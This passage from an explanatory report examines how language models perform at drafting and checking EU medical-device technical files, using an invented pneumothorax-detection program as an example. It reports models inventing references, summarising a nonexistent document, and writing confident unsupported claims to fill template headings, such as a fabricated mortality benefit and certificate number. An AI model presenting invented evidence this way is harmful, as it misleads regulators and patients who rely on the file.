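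Instructions also affect accuracy. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 models with publicly available weights. Spelling out the inclusion and exclusion criteria raised the average screening score by 28.8%, on a measure that penalises missed papers more than false inclusions. Combining the votes of several models found every eligible paper in the test set and cut the human screening work by about 90%. However, precision was only 27.5%, so almost three in four of the papers the models kept were irrelevant. At that precision, the company would have to read 69 papers to find its 19, about as many as the 71 its evaluators read in full.

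Single models can also have high recall, the share of eligible studies a tool finds. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 had perfect or near-perfect recall across five reviews. Models also differ in the errors they make. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* recommends Gemini 2.5 Pro when the priority is to avoid missing studies and GPT-5 when it is to avoid including irrelevant ones.

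### Data extraction

Extraction errors are harder to notice later than screening errors because a wrong number looks like a correct one. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in literature reviews, warns that a single wrong effect size can corrupt an analysis without anyone noticing.

Accuracy depends heavily on what the tool has to extract. In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026), an agent using GPT-6 Astra found 91.1% of the planned activities in clinical trial protocols for medicines, but only 20.3% of the encounters, such as patient visits. That test covered only three protocols. Zabaleta and Lin found a similar range across 888 papers. Their models reached 97% accuracy for the publication year, but a clinical evaluation report depends far more on results and limitations. The strongest model recovered only 30% of the evaluation results and 25% of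 the limitations that human readers had recorded.

The study most relevant to diagnostic software is Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *EviStreams*. They tested how well GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted data from four groups of medical studies. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of correct values found. F1 was 0.85 to 0.90 for trials of preventive antibiotics, but only 0.74 to 0.76 for diagnostic-accuracy studies, the kind the pneumothorax company needs.

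The definition of each field often mattered more than the choice of model. On one form about diagnostic tests, removing the hints, rules and examples lowered Claude's F1 from 0.72 to 0.25. For the company, such a rule might be "record sensitivity per patient, from the test set only".

These scores somewhat understate the models' accuracy. When a specialist checked 1,003 disagreements between the models and the reference data, only 30% were model errors. Most of the others came from mistakes in the reference data, differing conventions or the scoring. The model errors included omitting rows and taking values from the wrong table or patient group.

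Tables are particularly hard to extract accurately. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted a 12-row table of cancer trial results in a single step, eight rows contained at least one error and two rows were missing. Several agents using the same model extracted the whole table correctly when they divided up the work.

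Comparing two models doesn't catch every error either. For *Video-Based Markerless Motion Capture for Clinical and Rehabilitation Biomechanics* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 filled in about 90 fields for each of 117 studies, and Gemini independently extracted the same data. The models disagreed on 156 of roughly 10,500 values, but the researchers eventually corrected 385 (about 3.7%), partly because both models had sometimes made the same mistake. A company that checked only the disagreements in such a table would miss more than half of the errors.

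People make extraction errors too, so it isn't fair to compare a tool with a perfect human reader. Across 4,495 data points, otto-SR was correct for 93.1% and the human researchers for 79.7%, though otto-SR still got about 310 values wrong.

The figures from device documents fall in a similar range. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to analyse public summaries of AI devices authorised in the United States. The model correctly identified the earlier device that the manufacturer had used for comparison 98% of the time. For 82% of devices it gave the exact number of test sites, and for 81% it correctly determined whether the summary mentioned clinical testing. In a sample of 78 devices, human readers agreed with each other on 91% of the details about validation studies.

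### Appraising the risk of bias

Reviewers appraise each study for features that could distort its result, such as test patients who also appeared in the training set. Agreement between otto-SR's judgements and the reference was measured on three standard appraisal tools using Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was close for randomised trials (0.98) and observational studies (0.95), and weakest for diagnostic-accuracy studies (0.74), which are appraised with QUADAS-2.

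This result is awkward for diagnostic software because most of the papers the pneumothorax company must appraise are diagnostic-accuracy studies. The figures cover 345 studies from 12 reviews, and newer models may do better.

### Citations

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply the missing reference without web search. The five models released in 2026 gave a non-existent paper in 35.3% of responses and a completely correct reference in 31.8%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave a completely correct reference in 54.6% of responses.

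Claude Opus 4.8 invented the fewest references, at 10.2% of all responses, but 52.1% of its responses gave no reference. About one in five of the references it did give were invented. Many references to real papers were also partly wrong, typically with the correct first author but made-up co-authors.

The test was hard because 50 of the 69 passages had contained a fabricated reference when they were published. An earlier comparison of ten models, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), found rates of invented references ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

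An agent that copies the whole record from a literature database avoids most of this problem. But Topaz and colleagues checked only whether the references were real and correctly described, so they did not measure how often such references fail to support the sentences that cite them.

### Regulatory questions and judgements

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tests assistants on 110 open questions about the AI Act. Experts wrote the questions and up to five points that each answer had to contain. Only two of five assistants built for regulatory work consistently did better than off-the-shelf systems, such as GPT-5.5 with web search. In a harder version, a simulated user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations, and the researchers scored the assistant's reply. The questions follow the law as of 1 May 2026, so an assistant could do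 well on them and still give deadlines that have since changed.

Virgolin and colleagues measure correctness as both the share of required points that an assistant gets right and the share of answers with every required point right. These scores can differ widely. If each answer needs four points and an assistant gets each one right 90% of the time, the first score is 90% and the second is about 66%, assuming independent errors.

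Veeva, which sells software to device companies, compared six models with experts in 2024. One task was to decide which of 13 programs count as medical devices under MDCG 2019-11. The models got between 9 and 13 right. When Veeva then gave them examples from the UK regulator that contained the answers, two models changed correct answers to wrong ones. In another task, two models summarised a document that didn't exist instead of the one Veeva had supplied. All six models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

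Current models still give inconsistent judgements. Suzuki sent 70 requests to each of 14 commercial deployments (models accessed through a particular provider's service). Each request contained one requirement and public documents on a blood glucose meter, and the model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki repeated every request five times a day for two days. Twelve of the 14 deployments changed at least one answer. On the first day alone, GPT-6 Astra changed its answer to 6 of the 70 requests through OpenAI's service, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 11 through Anthropic's.

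One requirement was to test at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The two opposite answers relied on different studies in the same document. A company that asked only once could have got any of the three answers, each with a plausible reason.

Suzuki also built a system that gave identical output every time, as long as the hardware and settings stayed the same. This makes it easier to see the effect of changing a document. But Suzuki didn't measure whether the answers were right, and a system that always gives the same answer can still be wrong.

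### Drafting whole documents

There is much less evidence on drafting for MDR files. In di Bello's study, ChatGPT first wrote a survey to collect safety and performance data on a gynaecological cream after its release. The survey was rated "Good", although it described symptom severity only in words, which ruled out statistical analysis.

ChatGPT also wrote a questionnaire for a usability test of a breast implant, using the implant's instructions. The first version asked only general questions, such as whether the instructions were clear. The questionnaire was still insufficient after two more prompts, the last of which explained in detail what a usability test is for. It should have checked whether surgeons could carry out each step and get the intended result.

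These two cases involve short documents and a model from 2024, so they don't show how well a current model would draft a clinical evaluation report. The second case illustrates the problem with judging drafts by their appearance, because a questionnaire about the clarity of the instructions can look complete to someone who has never run a usability test.

### Why an average says little about a file

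A tool that gets 99% of facts right sounds reliable. Suppose it drafts a clinical evaluation report with 300 facts, such as dates, document versions, sample sizes and test results, and that the errors are independent:

expected errors = 300 × 0.01 = 3

chance of no errors = 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

At 95% accuracy, the draft would contain 15 errors on average, and an error-free draft would be practically impossible. For a 95% chance of no errors, the tool would need to be about 99.98% accurate, which means making roughly one error per 5,800 facts.

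The average also doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose 270 of the facts are easy, such as names and dates, and the tool gets 99.9% of them right, but it gets only 91% of the other 30, which are results from tables. Overall accuracy is still 99%, but about 2.7 of the 3 expected errors are among the 30 results.

In practice, errors aren't independent, because a model that reads the wrong column may get every value in a table wrong. If the 300 facts came from 30 tables of ten, and the tool misread a whole table 1% of the time, the chance of an error-free draft would rise to about 74%. But each failure would produce ten wrong values that are consistent with each other, which makes them harder to spot than a single value that doesn't match the rest.

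Some facts also matter more than others. The pneumothorax program passed its accuracy test by a single image. Suppose it had found 179 of the 200 pneumothoraces, one too few to pass, and the draft had listed 180. If the other 299 facts were right, the draft would be 99.7% accurate, but it would wrongly show that the program had passed.

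## Where automated drafts help and where they mislead

A drafting tool's errors matter more in some parts of the technical documentation than in others. Someone will notice a report in the wrong folder and move it, but a sentence saying that radiologists tested the warnings looks the same whether or not anyone ran the test.

### The file, document by document

Automated drafting tools are most useful for work that a person can check against an existing source, such as an approved statement or a results table, and least suited to decisions that someone has to justify.

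| Document | Suitable work for a tool | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| Device description | Copying the approved intended purpose; finding places where the wording differs | Writing the intended purpose; choosing the class |
| Requirements table | Setting up rows; inserting document numbers and versions; finding broken links | Deciding what applies and whether the evidence is sufficient |
| Risk file | Listing hazards reported for similar devices; finding hazards without a control or test | Estimating probability and severity; accepting a risk |
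| Test reports | Building tables from the results; comparing releases | Setting acceptance criteria; confirming that a test took place |
| Clinical evaluation report | Search strings; removing duplicates; extraction tables | Claiming equivalence; weighing studies; judging benefit against risk |
| Instructions for use | First translations; comparing language versions | Choosing warnings; testing whether users understand them |
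| Declaration | Copying names and identifiers from a database | Confirming the certificate; signing |
| Surveillance plan and reports | Sorting complaints; counting events | Deciding what caused an event and whether to report it |

Short scripts can do some of the most useful checks without a language model. Team-NB asks manufacturers to keep each PDF to 100 MB or less and each file name, including its path, to 160 characters, and to give documents of ten pages or more a table of contents. A script can check all of this and confirm that the Basic UDI-DI is the same in the application, the declaration and the safety reports. Team-NB lists differences between them among the common faults.

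In the requirements table, a plausible standard can be the wrong one. Team-NB gives the example of a surgical mesh whose file cites a standard for vascular grafts without explaining why. The pneumothorax program has no electrical parts, but a language model might still cite IEC 60601-1, the standard for medical electrical equipment, because that standard appears in so many files for imaging devices.

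Writing search strings is a good task for a model because evaluators can test a string by running it and checking whether it finds relevant papers they already know, such as the chest-drain study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues.

Extraction tables need more care. Texta's *Generate a CER draft aligned to MDR/IVDR section headings* advertises a free tool that turns study abstracts into table rows, each with a quality rating. An abstract often doesn't contain enough information to rate a study's quality. For example, the manufacturer behind Study D would be unlikely to mention in its abstract that test patients had also appeared in the training set, so the tool could rate the study the best of the four. Texta does tell users that specialists must read the full papers and that the draft is not a regulatory submission.

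Proving equivalence is harder than claiming it. A drafting model could fill in a comparison table from a competitor's website and put "similar" in every row, even if nobody had run the two devices' networks on the same images.

Automated drafts can also present a selling point as a clinical benefit. According to Team-NB, a faster diagnosis can be a clinical benefit in an emergency such as a stroke, but treating more patients to save costs is not. A draft that lists "higher radiology throughput" as the pneumothorax program's main benefit would therefore fail to identify the clinical benefit that the evaluation has to assess. Drafted follow-up plans also lack detail. Team-NB warns against generic plans and wants to see how each one follows from the findings of the clinical evaluation. The pneumothorax company's plan has to include the test on 200 more portable films with pneumothorax, which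 no template would contain.

Al-Faruque reported in *Experts* (2025) that speakers at a conference in Rotterdam listed fast and accurate translation among the strengths of AI tools. But if a translation dropped the "not" from the warning that a missing flag does not exclude pneumothorax, it would reverse the meaning, and the company's test LAB-04 would still pass because it checks only that the text is present. A radiologist who speaks the language should therefore read each translated warning. According to Team-NB, poor translations of the technical documentation can also lead to extra questions and, at worst, a negative recommendation on the certificate.

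### A short draft with six faults

Before the pneumothorax company applies to its notified body, it has a language model draft a summary of the clinical evaluation and one entry in the declaration. (The draft is invented, like the device.)

> (1) PTX Flag diagnoses pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays of adult patients in emergency departments. (2) In a test on 1,000 images from three outside hospitals, its sensitivity was 90%, and it performed consistently on fixed and portable machines. (3) This met the predefined acceptance criterion of at least 90%. (4) In routine use, about 74% of flags can be expected to be correct. (5) Earlier reading of flagged images reduces deaths from pneumothorax (Study A).
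>
> Declaration, item 8: (6) Example Cert, number 0000; Annex IX; certificate QMS-0398.

A completeness check only tests whether every expected document, heading and field has content, so it misses all six faults. It would even reject the correct version of entry 6, which has no certificate number at this stage.

| No. | What the records contain | Check that catches the fault | Can a script do it? |
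|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The approved purpose is to "prioritise" images | Word-for-word comparison with the approved statement | Yes |
| 2 | 149 of 160 pneumothoraces flagged on images from fixed machines, but only 31 of 40 on portable films | Following each hazard in the risk file to its test result and then to the draft | Only in part |
| 3 | The limit was 85% for the lower end of the 95% interval | Comparison with the dated protocol, VAL-01 | Yes, if someone has stored the criteria separately |
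| 4 | 74% applies to a test set in which 20% of images show a pneumothorax; at 2%, the figure is 19% | Review by a statistician | Only with a rule that every predictive value needs a prevalence |
| 5 | Study A measured reading times, not deaths | Reading the cited paper | No |
| 6 | The notified body has not issued a certificate | Comparison with the certificate itself | Yes |

The first fault would place the program in class III, while the rest of the file supports class IIb. It is also the easiest to catch, provided the script checks every document, not just the official statement.

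The 90% in sentence 2 is correct and matches VAL-03. The fault is in "consistent performance", which gives no number to look up. Checking each claim against its source can't reveal a result that the draft leaves out, so the reviewer also has to start from hazard H-12, find the results for portable films, and check whether the text reports them.

The criterion in sentence 3 seems to come from the result, since both are exactly 90%. Team-NB accepts criteria that appear in the evaluation report instead of the plan, because the MDR doesn't say where they belong. But it still expects the manufacturer to define them in advance, so the reviewer needs a dated record of them and can't rely on the word "predefined".

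Sentence 4 would also pass a simple comparison of numbers, because 180 of the 244 flags in the test were correct. The draft's mistake is applying that figure to routine use.

The reference in sentence 5 is real, so software that only checks whether references exist would accept it. Team-NB expects manufacturers to submit copies of the papers they analyse, so the notified body's reviewer can open Study A and see that it contains nothing about deaths.

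Example Cert would spot the sixth fault immediately because it knows which certificates it has issued. The number could still cause harm if it stayed in the company's database and a script later copied it into the signed declaration.

Sentences 2, 4 and 5 are the most likely to get past a busy reader, because each contains a correct figure or a real paper. A corrected draft would read:

> PTX Flag flags frontal chest X-rays of adult emergency patients with suspected pneumothorax to prioritise them in the radiologist's worklist. In VAL-03, it flagged 180 of 200 pneumothoraces (90%; 95% interval 85.1% to 93.4%). The lower end of the interval met the 85% minimum set in VAL-01. The program flagged 149 of 160 (93.1%) on images from fixed machines but only 31 of 40 (77.5%) on portable films. If 2% of images show a pneumothorax, about 19% of flags will be correct. There are no data on whether the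 program reduces deaths.
>
> Declaration, item 8: Example Cert, number 0000; Annex IX; certificate not yet issued.

This version is less attractive and gives the notified body something to ask about. But the notified body was going to ask about the sensitivity on portable films anyway, so it is better for the company to raise it first.

### Headings without evidence

Most of these faults occur because a template requires text under each heading, and a language model can write text that fits the heading whether or not the company has evidence. A person who finds no data on deaths has to leave a gap, ask a colleague or knowingly make something up, but a model can complete the sentence without anyone making that choice.

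Templates can mislead even without AI. *Clinical Evaluation Report* (Eidel, 2022) offers a free template for medical software with favourable conclusions already written in. Its last section states that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks by so much that further clinical investigations are "unnecessary". For companies without usability information, the template supplies a sentence saying that the literature review found no additional insights on usability. A reader can't tell from that sentence whether someone searched carefully and found nothing, searched badly or never searched.

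Eidel labels some of these passages as examples, and the template requires manufacturers to include unfavourable data. But a company that only filled in the blanks would have a favourable report before anyone had weighed the evidence. A language model given the same template could work the device's name, patients and test results into the standard conclusion, which would then no longer look like standard text.

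Drafting tools will probably reduce the number of incomplete submissions, but they could also make gaps harder to notice. A reviewer who sees an empty section knows that something may be missing. If the section contains two pages of generated text, the reviewer has to read them to find out.

Consistency can also mislead, for similar reasons. DQS's *Improving MDR technical documentation* describes a good file as a connected system rather than a collection of separate reports. A tool can quickly make documents agree, but if it copies the 74% into the clinical evaluation report, the instructions and the brochure, a reviewer who compares the three will find no contradiction.

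### People copy and overstate too

Consultants copied text from earlier projects and marketing departments overstated results long before language models existed. The common faults that Team-NB lists include safety summaries whose patient section repeats the section for doctors, and files that leave out test reports the manufacturer already has. One AI system did better than graduate-level researchers at literature screening and data extraction.

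A fair comparison therefore sets a checked AI draft against the report the company would otherwise submit. Al-Faruque reports that Andrew Gibson of the consultancy Akra Team and Carole Robin of the testing company Eurofins estimated at the Rotterdam conference that specialised tools could save researchers 60% to 80% of their time. Robin added that generative AI shifts the effort of verification but does not remove the need for it.

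Suppose a clinical evaluation report takes 100 hours to write by hand, and automated drafting reduces that to 20 to 40 hours, as the speakers estimate. If their estimate excludes checking, and the report contains 300 facts that each take five minutes to check, checking adds 25 hours, for a total of 45 to 65. The company would still save at least a third of the time. A writer compiling the same facts by hand just before a deadline may not check any of them.

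This is a strong argument for using drafting tools, but only if the company spends some of the saved time on checking. A checker may also miss problems that a writer would notice. Someone who builds the results table from VAL-03 sees that the portable-film figure is based on only 40 pneumothoraces, but someone given the sentence "sensitivity was 90%" with a link to the report may confirm the number and move on. It is also hard to stay suspicious when a draft is 99% accurate, because a checker confirms about 99 facts for every error.

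### Safeguards

The company finishes and approves its test reports before a tool drafts anything based on them, and it gives the tool only the approved versions. Otherwise the tool may describe a planned test as completed, because a test's protocol and report share many sentences.

**A located source for every claim.** Team-NB advises manufacturers to list their claims in a table in the clinical evaluation report, with a reference to the data behind each one. The company can fill in this table before it generates any prose:

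| Claim | Located source | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The program flagged 31 of 40 pneumothoraces on portable films | VAL-03, version 1, section 5 | Keep |
| About 19% of flags are correct | Calculation from VAL-03 at a prevalence of 2% | Keep, and state the prevalence |
| Radiologists read unflagged images as carefully as before | No data | State as an assumption; plan a study |
| Earlier reading reduces deaths | No data; Study A measured reading times | Delete |

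To be a located source, the entry should give the page or table, not just "Study A", so that the checker can find the passage and see whether it supports the claim.

The instructions to the model, the template and the software that checks for completeness should all allow "no data" as an answer. If the software treats it as an error, somebody will eventually replace it with text that hides the gap. When the gap is visible, the company can run a study, narrow the claim or explain why the gap is acceptable.

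The emergency radiologist on the evaluation team decides whether a sensitivity of 77.5% on portable films is acceptable, and records the reasons with their name and the date. An entry that read "Reviewed by the regulatory team" would not show who made the decision or whether that person was qualified to make it. Gibson wants people to oversee the search and appraisal as well as the drafting, and wants the clinical evaluator to be able to sign off on the work.

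For each automated draft, the company records the drafting tool's name, the model version, the date, the instructions and the versions of the source documents. If it later discovers that drafts from one model version confused sensitivity with specificity, it can find every document that version was used to write. It also has to keep the draft itself, because the same instructions may produce different text later.

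Clause 4.1.6 of ISO 13485 requires companies to validate the software they use in their quality management system before first use and, where appropriate, after changes. A tool that drafts controlled documents reasonably falls under this clause. The validation effort must be proportionate to the risk, so a tool that drafts clinical conclusions needs much more testing than one that only checks the length of file names.

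The pneumothorax company could test whether its tool invents evidence by removing one report at a time from the input and requesting the section that depends on it. The correct answer is "no data". Even if the tool gave that answer in 60 out of 60 independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), so the drafts would still need checking. The company should also plant known faults, such as the six above, in a finished report and count how many its reviewers catch, because they are part of the process too. It should repeat the tests when the supplier replaces the model.

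The technical file contains confidential information, such as training settings, security weaknesses and perhaps complaints with details about patients. Before uploading any of it, the company needs to know where the drafting tool's supplier stores the data, who can read them, when the supplier deletes them and whether it trains its models on them. The company should remove patient details that the task doesn't require. For the most sensitive documents, it can run a model on its own computers.

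### What regulators and professional bodies have said

The MDR and IVDR do not forbid AI-written files or lower the standard for them. The notified bodies have published little on the subject. Team-NB's *Position Paper list* of 30 June 2026 includes three papers about AI, but all three concern the AI Act or devices that use AI. DQS likewise describes the AI passages in Team-NB's documentation guide as covering topics such as training and test data.

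The clearest official statement comes from the United States and concerns medicines. In April 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet the agency's manufacturing rules. When inspectors asked about violations, staff replied that they had not known about some legal requirements because the AI agent had not told them.

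The FDA did not object to the use of AI itself. AGG's *Won't Get Fooled Again*, a law firm's commentary, quotes its instruction that a company using AI to create documents "must review" them for accuracy and compliance. The letter has no force in Europe, and it doesn't show that the AI documents were worse than those the staff would have written. The company also had more basic problems. RAPS's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* reports that the quality unit had failed to make sure staff reviewed batch records before releasing products. But the staff's explanation illustrates a risk for device companies too, because someone who relies on a tool to learn what the law requires can't notice when the tool leaves out a requirement.

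RAPS, an international society for people who work in regulatory affairs, held its *AI in Regulatory Conference* in Barcelona on 5 and 6 November 2026. According to RAPS's *AI in regulatory*, one panel recommended a risk-based approach over the whole life of an AI tool, with measures beyond validation to catch problems. Another panel, covered in RAPS's *Experts*, expected specialised tools to save device companies time and money but thought they depended on subject experts staying in control. In a third discussion, described in RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*, speakers warned against relying too heavily on AI.

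Speakers in Barcelona that week also expected AI to change regulatory jobs without replacing them, and considered professionals themselves responsible for understanding what the tools can and can't do, according to RAPS's *AI won’t erase jobs, but regulatory professionals need to be vigilant*. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover how many errors are acceptable or how to check for them. For now, each manufacturer has to decide that itself and be able to defend the decision in an audit.

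### When the notified body uses AI

Notified bodies have begun to use similar tools. At a panel in Lisbon in May, Sebastian Fischer described an internal system at the notified body TÜV SÜD, which trained it on data that manufacturers volunteered (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Euro Convergence*). The system checks whether files are complete, compares blocks of text, recognises references to standards and marks changes between versions. GMED, another notified body, is moving more slowly. Its representative, Tom Patten, said that it had built its online application platform first and was discussing ways to review manufacturers' data without removing them from the manufacturers' systems.

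The moderator, the lawyer Erik Vollebregt, had noticed that some auditors' questions had become more polished and more numerous, which he took as a sign that they were using AI. An AI tool may help a reviewer notice that the instructions omit the result for portable films, but it may also generate thirty questions about wording that the manufacturer has to answer. Once the limit on interruptions applies, the notified body will have good reason to remove the trivial questions before sending the list.

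Vollebregt said that qualified staff at the notified body must approve all findings and decisions. His other conditions for using AI included traceability, validation of the tools, confidentiality and permanent deletion of confidential data. Fischer added that people must base their decisions on the documentation itself, not on a model's summary. In the six-fault draft, for example, a summary of sentence 2 would probably repeat the 90% and leave out portable films again.

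UKAS and DAkkS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) gives more detailed advice. UKAS and DAkkS, the national accreditation bodies of the United Kingdom and Germany, confirm that organisations such as laboratories and certifiers are competent. Their bulletin covers accredited bodies in general, creates no new requirements and doesn't specifically address the MDR, but its distinctions would suit notified bodies well.

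The bulletin distinguishes between using AI for administrative support, using it for advice and trying to delegate decisions to it. Translating an ordinary email is administrative, but translating technical documentation that an assessor will rely on is part of the assessment and so needs stricter controls. If a tool gives advice, the organisation has to validate it and train staff to recognise automation bias. People must make the final decision on conformity. Accredited bodies have to tell their accreditation body when they introduce AI, and explain what the system does and how much they rely on it.

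Using language models on both sides adds a risk, because the manufacturer's model and the notified body's model can make the same mistake. The first might write "consistent performance" and the second might judge the passage complete and well supported, without anyone having opened the table for portable films. The reviewer can reduce this risk by tracing some important claims to the original records without using the tool's summary.

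Vollebregt went further and imagined the AI systems of manufacturers and notified bodies dealing with each other directly, approving simple matters and referring the rest to people. This could save weeks on a corrected address or a missing page. Deciding what counts as simple would be difficult, since even a one-line change to the flagging threshold would need a person's judgement.
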